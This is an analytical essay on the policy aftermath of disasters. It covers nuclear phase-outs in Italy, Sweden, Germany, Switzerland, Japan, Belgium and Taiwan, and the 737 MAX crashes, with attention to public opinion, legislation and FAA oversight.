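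An opposition party collected signatures for another referendum. The Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza 28/2011* (2011) admitted it on 12 January 2011, two months before the tsunami struck Fukushima. The accident therefore did not cause the vote, although it changed the mood in which Italians voted.

The government first responded with a moratorium. World Nuclear News' *Italy announces nuclear moratorium* reported that the minister responsible, Paolo Romani, wanted decisions "not influenced by the emotions of the moment". The government then changed the law that the referendum would have repealed, which might have made the vote unnecessary, but judges rewrote the question to cover the new provisions. Blitz Quotidiano reported that the Constitutional Court found the new question clear because it aimed to keep nuclear energy out of the country's energy production. This question was much closer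 to one about nuclear power itself than anything on the ballot in 1987.

On 12 and 13 June more than 94 per cent of voters chose to repeal the programme, cancelling some 70 legal and regulatory measures. That figure is a poor measure of how divided the country was, because opponents of a repeal in Italy can stay at home and hope that turnout falls below the half needed for a valid result. Getting enough people to vote was the harder task. An opinion article in openDemocracy argued that a vote on water privatisation, held on the same days, did more than Fukushima to bring them out. The article gives no data for this, but a popular question on the same ballot could easily have lifted turnout above half.

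Enel left the French reactor project in December 2012. By then the halt had survived an attempt to end it by a government that had a large majority, a statute and a commercial partner.

### The law of 2026

The next attempt moved more slowly. Parliament asked the government in May 2023 to consider nuclear power again, and ministers approved a draft law in October 2025. The Chamber passed it on 4 June 2026 by 155 votes to 86, and the Senate on 23 September by 81 to 51. It came into force as Law 169 on 15 October, according to *The Return Of Sustainable Nuclear Power* (2026) by the law firm ADVANT Nctm.

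The new nuclear law is an enabling law, which sets out principles and leaves the government to write the detailed rules. Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) stresses that it authorises no plant and names no site. The government has twelve months to issue decrees on reactor types, licensing, safety, waste and compensation for host communities. On 27 November 2026, the energy minister, Gilberto Pichetto Fratin, said proposals for all the decrees would arrive in about ten days (Teleborsa, *Nucleare, Pichetto*, 2026). He has suggested the first plants might open in 2033 or 2034, but the law sets no opening date.

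Opinion had shifted by the time parliament acted. The polling firm SWG found in late 2024 that 48 per cent of Italians would support building nuclear plants in the country and 24 per cent would oppose it. Supporters also had new arguments, including climate targets, dependence on imported energy, and smaller reactors that they could present as different from those voters had rejected. Grandi objects that these are still fission reactors and that parliament is therefore restoring what voters repealed, and he wants another referendum.

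Italy still has trouble finding places willing to host nuclear sites. It has been planning a national store for radioactive waste for years, but none of the places judged suitable has agreed to take it. Parliament has removed the legal obstacle to new plants in principle, but a plant will still need a community that wants it.

### Sweden voted earlier and changed its mind sooner

Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in March 1980, a year after Three Mile Island. All three options on the ballot accepted that nuclear power would eventually end, and parliament then set 2010 as the target. But the plan let Sweden finish the reactors it was building and run them for decades. It closed only two of its twelve before 2010, when parliament voted to let companies replace old reactors with new ones.

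Sweden decided to end nuclear power much sooner after an accident than Italy did, and its parliament formally adopted the policy, but Sweden did not end nuclear power as promised. Italy closed its reactors, probably because it had less to lose. Sweden relied on its reactors for a large share of its electricity, whereas Italy had only three, with a modest combined output. The Swedish deadline was also thirty years away, which left the cost and the hard part of the decision to later politicians. Labbate notes that Sweden, Switzerland and France all announced cuts to their nuclear plans at some point, but none gave up nuclear power as completely as Italy.

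### Causes other than alarm

Chernobyl also affected Swedish politics. Adrian Mehic (2023), in *The Electoral Consequences of Environmental Accidents*, treated the fallout as a natural experiment, because wind and rain determined which Swedish municipalities received the most radioactive caesium. Mehic compared contamination in each municipality with votes for the Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988, and adjusted for views on nuclear power before the accident. People in areas with more fallout were more likely to vote Green.

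In surveys of individual voters, opposition to nuclear power grew in the contaminated areas, and people who followed local media closely accounted for the change. Fallout is invisible, so most residents could only have learned about it from the news or the authorities. This suggests that alarm was part of the cause, but its effect depended on local reporting and on a party that could win the votes. Even so, having a Green Party in parliament was not enough to preserve the phase-out.

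The economists Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang compared reactor construction worldwide before and after Chernobyl, and found that the slowdown was concentrated in democracies. If fear had been enough, construction should have slowed in autocracies too, unless people there were less afraid. Elections, courts and referendums give alarmed citizens a way to stop a project, and the Italian campaigners used all three.

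Many democracies were heading for a slowdown in reactor construction even without Chernobyl. American utilities, for example, had cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973. If construction in the democracies was about to fall for economic reasons, the comparison of the years before and after 1986 would wrongly attribute some of that fall to the accident.

Makarin, Qian and Wang also argue that fossil-fuel interests contributed to the slowdown. Coal, oil and gas companies gain when a country does not build reactors, and they can press their case through democratic politics. An accident would help them by making their existing position more popular.

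How far this applies to Italy is unclear. Its 1988 energy plan aimed to raise the share of gas from 21 to 28 per cent and that of coal from 10 to 16 per cent by 2000, so both industries stood to gain. But the referendum also abolished payments to towns that accepted coal plants, and the Lega per l'Ambiente, a leading environmental group, opposed new coal plants as well as nuclear ones. Local resistance to power stations of every kind had held up the programme for a decade before Chernobyl, and it explains more of the Italian halt than any lobby does.

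## Why did some exits from nuclear power after Fukushima last and others not?

Germany, Switzerland, Belgium and Taiwan all moved towards giving up nuclear power in the years around the Fukushima accident of March 2011, but only Germany has finished its exit and kept to it. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025. Taiwanese voters backed a return to nuclear power in November 2026, and the Swiss will vote in February 2027 on lifting their ban on new plants. Japan stopped all its reactors after the accident but never decided to give them up, and has restarted 15. Germany's early law helps explain why its exit lasted, but early legislation does not account for the other four cases. The outcomes depended at least as much on whether the reactors were still usable and whether a large party still wanted them.

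### How far opinion moved

The Belgian Nuclear Research Centre had surveyed attitudes to nuclear power since 2002, so there are Belgian data from before the accident. *Media reporting and changes in public opinion after Fukushima nuclear accident* (Perko, Turcanu and Gennen, 2012) compares the centre's 2009 survey with interviews of 1,020 people in May and June 2011. Support for nuclear power fell from 32 to 18 per cent, and opposition rose from 24 to 45 per cent. In both years, more than a third of respondents took no side.

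In 2002, 66 per cent of Belgians thought reducing the number of nuclear plants in Europe was a good cause. By 2009 only 47 per cent did, and after the accident the figure rose to 61 per cent. The 2009 baseline was two years old when the accident happened, so if the share had kept falling until early 2011, the accident changed more minds than these figures suggest.

Most of the news coverage had faded by the time the interviewers started work. Two Belgian newspapers, Le Soir and De Standaard, printed 69 articles about the accident in the first week and six in the ninth. That implies a half-life of about 16 days, much longer than the day or two for coverage of ordinary American disasters. Three of the last six articles dealt with the future of nuclear energy, which had been a small part of the early coverage.

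Switzerland has better evidence on the years that followed. An annual survey asked about 700 people to rate their worry about radioactive contamination from 1 to 10. The average stayed between 4.9 and 5.3 from 2003 to 2010, then rose from 5.1 to 5.7 in 2011. According to the title of the polling firm's report for 2012, the Fukushima effect had almost fizzled out.

Opinion about nuclear power itself changed much more slowly. In *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima*, Kristiansen, Bonfadelli and Kovic (2016) surveyed separate Swiss samples of 657 people in March 2012, 1,013 in March 2013 and 1,000 in May and June 2014. On a scale from 1 (in favour) to 4 (against), the averages were 2.9, 2.9 and 2.8. The last change was statistically significant but tiny, about a ninth of a standard deviation, and the Swiss still leaned against nuclear power in 2014. Kristiansen and colleagues conclude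 that opinion was drifting back to its level before the accident, but their first survey came a year after it, so they had no earlier data of their own for comparison.

They also suggest that the Fukushima effect has something "akin to a half-life". They base this on men and women giving noticeably different answers in 2014 but not in 2012 or 2013, as if the usual social divisions were returning. One variable in one year is weak evidence for that. A firmer result is that in all three surveys the best predictor of people's opinion was whether they thought the benefits of nuclear power justified the risks. An earlier Swiss study by Visschers and Siegrist, covering the months before and after the accident, found that Fukushima had not changed how such beliefs were related to one another. If so, higher energy prices could restore support for nuclear power without making anybody less afraid of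 it.

About a month after the accident, Jones, Elgueta and Eiser asked 140 staff and students at the University of Sheffield to design an electricity supply for Britain (*Reconciling nuclear risk*, 2015). The participants had to meet all demand using coal, gas, nuclear power, renewables and imports, with no more than half coming from any one source. They chose about as much nuclear power as a similar group had in early 2010. Supporters of nuclear power kept their view mainly by stressing that Britain needed it, an argument that an accident in Japan does not weaken. University volunteers are not typical of the public, but national polls also found that British support dipped only briefly.

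In the United States, reactions to Fukushima seem to have depended on politics. Kristiansen and colleagues cite a study in which conservatives thought nuclear power less risky after the accident than before. *The impact of accident attention, ideology, and environmentalism on American attitudes* (2014) tested for this kind of reaction in an online panel surveyed in early 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill later that year, and just after Fukushima. The first survey provides a baseline from before both accidents, and the second allows a comparison with another kind of accident. But the last survey came too soon after Fukushima to show whether any change persisted.

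The evidence on whether opposition lasted is patchy, because none of these studies tracked opinion from before the accident to several years after it. The Swiss surveys suggest that most of the opposition present a year after the accident remained two years later, and Jones and colleagues cite research that found sustained increases in opposition in both Germany and Switzerland. Opinion in Britain changed little. Bauer and colleagues found that memories of earlier accidents explain such differences between countries better than objective factors do.

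### Germany legislated within six months

After the accident, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government imposed a moratorium on Germany's older reactors, and within six months a new law had set end dates for all 17 of the country's reactors.

After Chernobyl, most West Germans turned against nuclear energy, but the government left the Atomic Energy Act unchanged and created an environment ministry with responsibility for nuclear safety. According to Kelly's *Cascading Failures, Course Reversals, and Closures*, a student presentation at the College of Wooster, the pro-nuclear and anti-nuclear camps both hardened their positions after that accident. After Fukushima, by contrast, Merkel changed her mind, her Christian Democrats moved with her, and the pro-nuclear camp collapsed.

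The press had changed much less than the politicians. Kelly sampled ten articles from each of two newspapers in the six months before the accident, and ten more from each in the six months after. Negative articles rose from two to three in the conservative Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung and stayed at eight in the left-wing Neues Deutschland. Samples this small could easily miss a modest shift, but they show no sign of a sudden change of position.

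Germany had already legislated a phase-out under a government of Social Democrats and Greens, and Merkel's coalition had postponed it only months before the Fukushima accident. The 2011 law therefore returned to a policy that much of the country had wanted for years. Germany closed its last reactors even though the war in Ukraine had pushed up energy prices, and it had none in operation in late 2026.

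### Switzerland took six years

Three energy companies had applied in 2008 for permits to build new reactors in Switzerland. Opinion was almost evenly divided just before the accident, at least in the important canton of Berne, where 51.2 per cent of voters in February 2011 favoured a new plant to replace the existing one.

After the accident, the Swiss government decided to phase out nuclear power but set no closing date for the existing reactors. The exit became binding in 2017, when voters approved a new energy strategy that banned the construction of nuclear plants. The Mühleberg reactor closed in 2019. The other four still run, and they generated 32 per cent of the country's electricity in 2023, according to ABC Color's *Suiza votará en referéndum si levanta el veto a nuevas centrales nucleares* (2026).

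The attempt to lift the Swiss ban began with a popular initiative, "Stop the Blackout". The government rejected the initiative but offered a counter-proposal, an amendment to the Nuclear Energy Act that would allow new plants again. Parliament passed the amendment on 18 June 2026, according to News.at's *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf* (2026). Within three months, opponents had collected more than 125,000 signatures to force a popular vote, which is scheduled for 28 February 2027.

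Swissinfo's *Swiss to vote on nuclear power, foie gras and naturalisation* reports that the right-wing People's Party, the centre-right Radical-Liberals and business representatives support the initiative, while the Greens, Social Democrats, Liberal Greens and some members of the Centre Party oppose the change. ABC Color links the revived debate to rising energy prices and fears of shortages caused by the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East.

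Opponents of new Swiss nuclear plants argue that politicians are overruling the people, the same argument that has protected Italy's halt. Swissinfo's *Swiss to vote on referendum against new nuclear power plants* reports their coalition's claim that the public has spoken three times, in 2017, 2023 and 2024. Only the 2017 vote banned new reactors. The other two were on a climate law and an electricity law, though the coalition interprets them as votes for renewable energy.

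### Japan kept its regulator and restarted its reactors

Japan had the strongest reason to give up nuclear power but never passed a law to do so. Public opinion turned sharply against it, and in December 2011 the newspaper Asahi Shimbun reported a poll in which 57 per cent of Japanese opposed nuclear power. The operators shut down all the country's reactors. The most lasting legal change came in 2012, when Japan replaced its discredited regulator with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, whose safety review a reactor must pass before it can restart.

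The shutdown therefore had no end date and was not backed by a ban. Each reactor stayed idle until its owner could satisfy the authority and, in practice, the governor of the prefecture. By its 2014 energy plan, the government already aimed to minimise dependence on nuclear power rather than end it. In the plan of February 2025, it dropped that phrase and called for the maximum use of existing plants.

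Japan has restarted its reactors slowly. *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026*, an overview on Nippon.com, counts 15 restarts since the accident. In January 2026 Tokyo Electric Power, which owns the wrecked Fukushima plant, restarted its first reactor since the accident, a unit at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa that had been idle for 13 years and 10 months. In July 2026 the government announced that it wanted to replace two to five reactors by the 2040s.

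The new regulator still has some power. In January 2026 another company, Chubu Electric Power, admitted that it might have underestimated the earthquakes its Hamaoka plant could face. In July the authority announced that the company had tried to cover up evidence after an investigation started. In September, Chubu's president and chairman resigned and the company withdrew its application to restart two reactors. The scandal revived public distrust fifteen years after the accident, under a government that wants more nuclear power. The procedure for deciding which reactors may run has survived in Japan, much as the reforms after Three Mile Island outlasted the pause in licensing.

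### Belgium repealed a law older than the accident

Jones and colleagues and Kristiansen and colleagues list Belgium among the countries that turned away from nuclear power after Fukushima. But its phase-out law dates from 2003, eight years before the accident and 17 years after Chernobyl, according to Dir.bg's Bulgarian news report *Белгия заплаши да национализира атомните централи в страната*. The law required each reactor to close after 40 years and all nuclear generation to stop by the end of 2025.

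Surveys show that Belgians had become less keen on closing plants while the law was in force, until the Fukushima accident reversed the trend. The accident may well have helped the law, although polls cannot show what parliament would have done had it not happened.

Concern about electricity supplies then weakened the law in stages. In 2022 the government and the plants' French owner, Engie, agreed to run the two newest reactors, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, until 2035. Parliament repealed the whole law in May 2025, seven months before the deadline. The other five reactors shut permanently between 2022 and 2025.

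Prime Minister Bart De Wever's government now wants the state to buy all seven reactors, including the closed ones. Negotiations began in April 2026 and missed target dates at the end of September and on 4 November. World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026) gives the new date as 12 December. The government has prepared draft laws for a compulsory takeover in case the talks fail.

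Even a successful deal would restore little of the old capacity. The Brussels Times' *Belgian government and Engie miss second deadline for nuclear reactor takeover deal* reports that only two reactors, and possibly a third, may be suitable for longer operation. The incentive to keep them is strong, since wholesale electricity averaged €174 per megawatt-hour in October 2026, nearly double the reference price of just over €90 the state guarantees for the two running reactors.

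### Taiwan closed its plants after voters rejected the law

In Taiwan, opposition to nuclear power came mainly from one party. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) has opposed it since the party was founded in 1986, while its rival, the Kuomintang, built all three of the island's nuclear plants, according to Global Taiwan Institute's *From “Nuclear-Free Homeland” to Pragmatic Pivot* (2026). The DPP won the election of January 2016 on a promise to end nuclear power by 2025, and soon afterwards, more than five years after Fukushima, it wrote the deadline into the Electricity Act.

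Taiwan's voters chose to abolish the amendment in a referendum in November 2018, but the exit went ahead. Two months later the economy minister ruled out any extensions or restarts, citing "strong public objection" among other reasons. He could do this because each reactor was licensed for 40 years and had to stop then unless its licence was extended, whatever the Electricity Act said. The last two reactors, at Maanshan, went offline in July 2024 and May 2025.

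By then the Kuomintang and the smaller Taiwan People's Party together held a majority in the legislature, which voted a few days before the final closure to allow reactors to run for 60 years. A referendum on restarting Maanshan in August 2025 won a majority of the votes cast but fell short of the legal threshold, as Berliner Zeitung's *Kehrtwende bei der Atomkraft* reports. The state power company submitted a restart plan in March 2026, and World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026) reported in September that the regulator had finished examining it. The economy minister has said the plant could not reopen before 2028.

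On 28 November 2026 Taiwanese voters backed the use of nuclear power by about 62 per cent to 38, on preliminary results. The 7.4 million votes in favour represented 37 per cent of the electorate, above the required quarter. According to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026), the result does not repeal the remaining phase-out provisions or authorise a restart. The cabinet said it respected the vote and would speed up renewable energy.

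### Does early legislation explain the differences?

The table sets out what bears on the hypothesis in each of the five countries.

| Country | Time from accident to binding decision | Legal form | Opinion | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Less than six months | Statute with end dates for all 17 reactors | Sustained rise in opposition after the accident | No reactor in operation |
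| Switzerland | Six years | Ban on new plants, approved by voters | Leaned against nuclear power in 2014; 125,000 signatures against repeal in 2026 | Ban in force until at least the vote of February 2027 |
| Japan | About a year and a half | New regulator and safety reviews, no ban | 57% against in December 2011; renewed distrust in 2026 | 15 reactors restarted |
| Belgium | Law passed eight years before the accident | Statute with a 40-year limit and a 2025 deadline | 45% against in 2011 | Law repealed, two reactors running |
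| Taiwan | More than five years | Deadline in the Electricity Act, plus expiring licences | Voters against the law in 2018, 62% for nuclear power in 2026 | No reactor in operation, restart under review |

Germany and the Japanese regulator fit the hypothesis well, but Switzerland does not. Five years after the accident, the halt to new Swiss plants still rested on a political decision that had not gone to the voters, and Fukushima had long been off the front pages. The halt lasted anyway, and it was a real restriction because three companies had wanted to build. The government started work on the new policy in 2011, so the Swiss case supports, at most, the weaker idea that an early start is enough.

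Belgium and Taiwan are weaker evidence about timing after an accident, because Belgium's law came before Fukushima and Taiwan's followed a change of government. But they show how much can depend on what happens if nobody acts. In both countries, a 40-year operating limit closed reactors when many politicians had lost enthusiasm for the policy. In Taiwan, closures continued even after voters had struck out the phase-out deadline. The limit helped the government only while its opponents lacked the votes to change it.

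Energy prices explain the timing of the reversals better than early legislation. Belgium extended two reactors in 2022 and repealed its law in 2025, and the Swiss and Taiwanese campaigns gathered strength as fuel prices rose. In Taiwan, business groups pressed for a restart when the state power company's gas costs had risen more than NT$70 billion (US$2.15 billion) above their level before the war in the Middle East, according to Liu (2026), in *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom*. Growing demand for electricity from chip factories and data centres strengthened the case for nuclear power in Taiwan and Japan. But Germany closed its last reactors despite high prices, and Taiwanese voters had already rejected the phase-out law in 2018, well before the price shock.

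Closed plants are harder to bring back, which may be the simplest reason the German exit has held and is the main reason the Italian halt lasted. Whether a closed plant can restart depends on how far its owner has dismantled it and whether the law would let it run again. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa came back after almost 14 years because its owner had kept it fit to run, and Taiwan's power company had a restart plan for Maanshan within a year of the last closure. Belgium, by contrast, has found that most of its closed reactors would probably stay closed even if the state owned them.

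Opposition that predated the accident helps explain why countries adopted an exit, but it does not reliably predict whether they kept it. Taiwan's DPP had opposed nuclear power for three decades before it adopted the phase-out, and Belgium had its phase-out law before 2011, yet both exits have been at least partly reversed. Germany, which kept its exit, also had an old and strong anti-nuclear movement. The clearest difference is that Germany's largest pro-nuclear party came to support the exit in 2011, while the Kuomintang never did and eventually gained enough allies to change the law.

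That contrast rests on two countries, and Germany differs from Taiwan in many other ways, such as how easily it can import electricity from its neighbours. Switzerland will be a better test in February 2027, when voters decide whether to keep its ban. Energy prices are high, the government and parliament want to lift the ban, and the country's reactors are still running, but the ban was approved by popular vote. If voters keep it, neither prices nor agreement among the parties can be the whole explanation.

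## What did the 737 MAX crashes change after passengers returned?

The two 737 MAX crashes changed how the US government supervises aircraft design more than they changed what passengers buy. In early December 2020 most Americans told pollsters they were unlikely to fly on the aircraft, but its first US flights later that month were nearly full. By then Congress had passed a law giving the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) more control over the company engineers who approve designs on its behalf. The law has survived, although Congress relaxed one of its deadlines in 2022. In 2024 a panel blew out of another MAX.

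### Two crashes and a twenty-month grounding

The Lion Air crash of 29 October 2018 killed all 189 people on board, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash of 10 March 2019 killed all 157, according to AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash. After the second, China grounded it first, and the FAA followed within days. This agrees with research DeLeo and colleagues cite, in which a single event seldom opens a policy window but repeated failures can.

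In both crashes, a false sensor reading triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down to guard against a stall. Boeing had sold the MAX as an update to its 737 family that would need little extra pilot training (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families*, 2026), and prosecutors later accused the company of misleading the FAA about the software.

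The FAA also relied on Boeing's own engineers to certify on its behalf that the company's designs met the rules, under a program called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The program lets the FAA avoid hiring a specialist for every component, but the engineers depend on the manufacturer for their jobs.

On 18 November 2020, the head of the FAA signed the order allowing the MAX to return once airlines had made design changes and trained their pilots. American Airlines flew the first US passengers on 29 December. China did not let the aircraft resume flights until 2023, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production*.

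### What people told pollsters

Surveys taken while the MAX was out of service suggested that airlines would struggle to fill it.

| Date | Who was asked | Willing to fly on it straight away |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | 1,756 people in Europe and North America who flew at least once a year (Barclays) | 19% |
| December 2019 | Americans who had heard of the aircraft's problems (Bank of America) | 20% |
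| December 2020 | 1,005 American adults (Reuters/Ipsos) | 26% |

The surveys used different wording and sampled different groups, so the small rise means little. In the Barclays survey, another 21 per cent said they would never be comfortable on the aircraft (Creedy, 2019, *Survey finds 1 in 5 will never be comfortable flying the MAX*).

*A Statistical Analysis of the Potential Impact of Boeing 737 MAX Crashes* (Zhang, 2020), a master's thesis at MIT, summarises a study in which the aviation researcher Stephen Rice repeated the same questions over six months in 2019. The share of people willing to fly on the MAX in future rose from 32 to 46 per cent, while the share with a fairly negative view stayed at 48 per cent. Nearly all the gain must therefore have come from undecided people. Hohenemser and Renn had expected undecided people to move the other way after a nuclear accident.

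The December 2020 poll shows how much alarm can depend on a reminder. Ipsos (2020) first asked how much confidence people had in the MAX, and 44 per cent were not sure, while another 25 per cent had little or none. After questions about the two crashes, 57 per cent said they were unlikely to fly on the aircraft "right now". According to a Reuters story carried by Lincoln Daily News, *U.S. fliers less familiar with Boeing 737 MAX crashes two years on*, pollsters had told respondents about the aircraft's safety problems.

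The reminder probably turned some uncertainty into reluctance, but its effect can't be measured because the two questions differed and Ipsos published no results for a comparison group without the reminder. The 57 per cent also includes many people who don't fly anyway, since 44 per cent of the sample said they had never flown for personal reasons even before the pandemic.

Memory of the crashes was fading slowly. Reuters reported that 39 per cent of adults were familiar with them, down from about half in an earlier poll, apparently from May 2019. Nobody could have known of the crashes before they happened, so the baseline is zero and the fall implies a half-life of roughly four to five years. That is much longer than any half-life of news coverage, but remembering a crash when a pollster mentions it takes less interest than following the news.

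### What passengers did after earlier crashes

Arnold Barnett, an MIT professor, has spent decades comparing what frightened passengers say with what they book. In a February 2020 article for INFORMS, a professional society of operations researchers, he predicted that the MAX would soon be "flying full" (*When Boeing’s 737 MAX Returns to the Skies*).

His main precedent was the McDonnell Douglas DC-10. On 25 May 1979 an engine broke off an American Airlines DC-10 taking off from Chicago, and the crash killed 273 people, two of them on the ground. Regulators grounded the type for 37 days. In *After the Crash*, Barnett and Lofaso (1983) used market-share data to see whether passengers had moved to other aircraft, correcting for other changes that could distort a before-and-after comparison. They detected no resistance to flying on the DC-10 less than a year after the crash. According to Zhang,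 fares on a given route were fixed at the time, so airlines could not have hidden passengers' fear by selling cheaper seats.

The DC-10's manufacturer recovered more slowly. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reported that the company was still struggling with the effects of the grounding a year after the plane returned to service.

After a second DC-10 disaster, at Sioux City, Iowa, in July 1989, Barnett, Menighetti and Prete studied reservations from travel agencies in five states (*The Market Response to the Sioux City DC‐10 Crash*, 1992). In the first few weeks, more than a third of the travellers who would normally have booked a DC-10 chose another aircraft. Within two months, bookings were within 10 per cent of their expected level, which implies that avoidance halved about every month. Again, the airlines do not seem to have cut DC-10 fares to win passengers back.

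Surveys can greatly exaggerate how many people will avoid an airline. In 2017 security officers dragged a bloodied passenger off a United Airlines flight. Among people who knew about it, 79 per cent said they would choose American over United if all else were equal, and 44 per cent said they would rather pay 30 per cent more for a connecting flight than fly United nonstop. United's traffic and profits then rose.

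Barnett also gave counterexamples. Southwest Airlines estimated that it lost $100 million in revenue after an engine explosion killed a passenger in 2018. US air travel was 19 per cent lower in November 2001, after the September 11 attacks, than a year earlier, and was still 9 per cent lower the following August. He thought the MAX differed because passengers in those cases could fear a repeat at any time, whereas the MAX would return only when experts broadly agreed that it was fixed. The distinction is sensible, but it is hard to test on so few cases. The DC-10, grounded in 1979, also returned to service after little more than a month, which left far less time for such an agreement to form.

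### What passengers did when the MAX returned

American Airlines ran 14 MAX flights between Miami and New York in the aircraft's first week back. It told passengers about the aircraft beforehand and let them change flights for free. All but one of the flights were more than 90 per cent full, although the airline had filled only 65 per cent of its seats in the first nine months of 2020 (Skift, 2021).

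This evidence is much weaker than it looks. Officials and aviation enthusiasts filled some of the seats on the first day, and the rest of the week included the New Year holiday. The travel analyst Henry Harteveldt told Skift that people who wanted to avoid the MAX would do so when booking, before the offer to switch. Nobody knows how many had already chosen another flight.

In early 2020, Zhang had looked for signs that travelers were avoiding the MAX when booking, by counting occupied seats on the seat maps of future American Airlines and Air Canada flights. On the routes in the thesis, there was no statistically significant difference in occupied seats between dates before and after the MAX was due to return. But few people were booking autumn trips because of the pandemic, and occupied seats are only a rough guide to sales. Barnett supervised Zhang, so much of the research against lasting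 avoidance comes from one group.

Half a year after the MAX returned to service, the trade journalists Russell and Unnikrishnan (2021) found in *The 737 Max Is Back* that most passengers did not know they were on one, and that those who did seemed not to care. This helps explain why passengers' behaviour differed from what people told pollsters. In the Ipsos survey, 64 per cent ranked the aircraft's maker or model among the three least important of nine considerations when buying a ticket, while 41 per cent ranked price first.

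Avoiding a particular aircraft can also be difficult. *'I want to get off the plane.'* (Buckley, 2024) describes a passenger who never wanted to fly on a MAX but ended up on one in 2023. Bookings can therefore understate passengers' fear of the plane, just as polls overstate how many avoid it.

Fares are also a poor guide to passengers' fear. Divakaruni and Navarro (2025), in *Capacity Disruptions and Pricing*, examined how the grounding affected US airlines and found that the effects on prices and costs varied by airline. Removing fuel-efficient aircraft changes costs and the supply of seats, and therefore fares, whether or not passengers are afraid.

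Airlines still want the aircraft. By October 2026, more than 30 customers were waiting for 1,555 of the largest version, the MAX 10, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way* (2026). Alaska Airlines ordered 105 of them in January 2026, two years after a panel blew out of one of its MAX 9s. Orders partly reflect a lack of alternatives, since Airbus is the only large rival. Sometimes they also reflect diplomacy. During President Trump's visit in 2026, China agreed to buy 200 Boeing aircraft, its first large order in nearly a decade.

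### The law of December 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act on 21 December 2020, just over 21 months after the second crash, and it became law six days later. Lawmakers included it in a bill that combined $1.4 trillion of government spending with pandemic relief, so blocking it would have meant holding up both.

The Act kept the ODA scheme but gave the FAA the power to approve and remove the company engineers who act on its behalf, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Manufacturers must adopt safety management systems, formal procedures for finding and dealing with hazards. Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification* adds that Congress authorised another $27 million a year for FAA staff, though an authorisation does not itself provide the money.

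Other provisions deal with what went wrong on the MAX. According to the trade publication AIN (2020), the Act adds a layer of review when a manufacturer seeks approval for a changed version of an existing aircraft, as Boeing did with the MAX. It covers cockpit alerts, pilot training and conflicts of interest among people who certify aircraft. AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”* also lists whistleblower protections and an independent review of Boeing's safety culture.

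Many of these measures had little effect when the Act passed. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Omnibus Bill Brings Changes to Aircraft Certification System* (2020), described the Act as laying the groundwork for new rules, which the FAA still had to write.

Several things seem to have kept attention on the subject for 21 months. Relatives of people killed in Ethiopia campaigned against what they called "excessive delegation" and thanked the leaders of the House and Senate committees by name when the bill passed. Committee leaders from both parties backed the bill after what their joint statement called "multiple reviews". Barnett noted in early 2020 that damaging revelations about Boeing had appeared regularly for a year.

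The grounding itself may have mattered most. News coverage of most crashes soon ends, but coverage of the MAX continued because airlines kept cancelling flights and Boeing kept missing its expected dates for the aircraft's return. The Act became law two days before the MAX carried US passengers again. Harteveldt expected people to hear little about the aircraft after a couple of weeks of uneventful flights, and Congress might have found it harder to act by then.

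### The deadline Congress relaxed

One of the Act's firmest requirements concerned cockpit alerts. Two years after the Act passed, the FAA could no longer certify a new airliner unless its alerting system helped pilots decide which problem to deal with first. As the December 2022 deadline approached, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, the smallest and largest versions, were still awaiting certification. Meeting the requirement would have meant redesigning the cockpit they shared with the other versions.

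Congress exempted both versions, again in a year-end spending bill, on condition that Boeing add specific safety improvements to the whole MAX family. Supporters of the exemption argued that pilots who move between versions are safer with the same cockpit. Critics could reply that Boeing had known about the deadline for two years. Boeing did not have to meet the general standard, but it did have to address the kind of sensor error that had triggered MCAS. Boeing (2026) lists an "enhanced Angle-of-Attack system" among the MAX 10's safety features. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and sensor readings of it were false in both crashes.

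Approval was slow even with the exemption. In its 2020 annual report, Boeing expected to deliver the first MAX 10 in 2023, but the FAA did not certify it until 20 October 2026, and deliveries should start in 2027. Stricter scrutiny probably caused part of the delay, but OPB reports both technical and regulatory hurdles.

### The door plug and the production limits

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused door opening, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 a few minutes after take-off. The FAA grounded MAX 9s with the same panel. The planes began carrying US passengers again about three weeks later.

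Passengers' alarm briefly returned. McCarthy (2024), in *Why a Boeing 737 Max filter on Kayak spiked in usage*, reports that people used the travel site's filter for MAX aircraft 15 times as often as usual in the six days after the accident. Kayak did not say how many people used it, and excluding the MAX from a search is easier than paying more to avoid it. Still, the increase shows that some travellers were ready to act on their fear almost five years after the second crash.

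The more lasting restriction was on production. The FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month so that the company would put quality before speed. That limit ended in October 2025, when Boeing could raise output to 42, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. In May 2026 the company completed the FAA's review for an increase to 47.

The FAA imposed this production cap under powers it already had, without a new law from Congress, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did after Three Mile Island. Boeing could increase output only by satisfying the regulator. The original limit lasted about 21 months, roughly as long as the grounding after the crashes. Boeing had a backlog of more than 6,200 commercial aircraft in April 2026, so each month under the cap delayed income it badly wanted. The FAA therefore kept the limit in place under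 considerable commercial pressure, long after the MAX 9 was flying again.

Some oversight continued in late 2026. On 23 November, Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) reported in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* that the FAA had added the 737 to its production approval for Boeing's factory in Everett, Washington. Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from the new assembly line there or speed up production.

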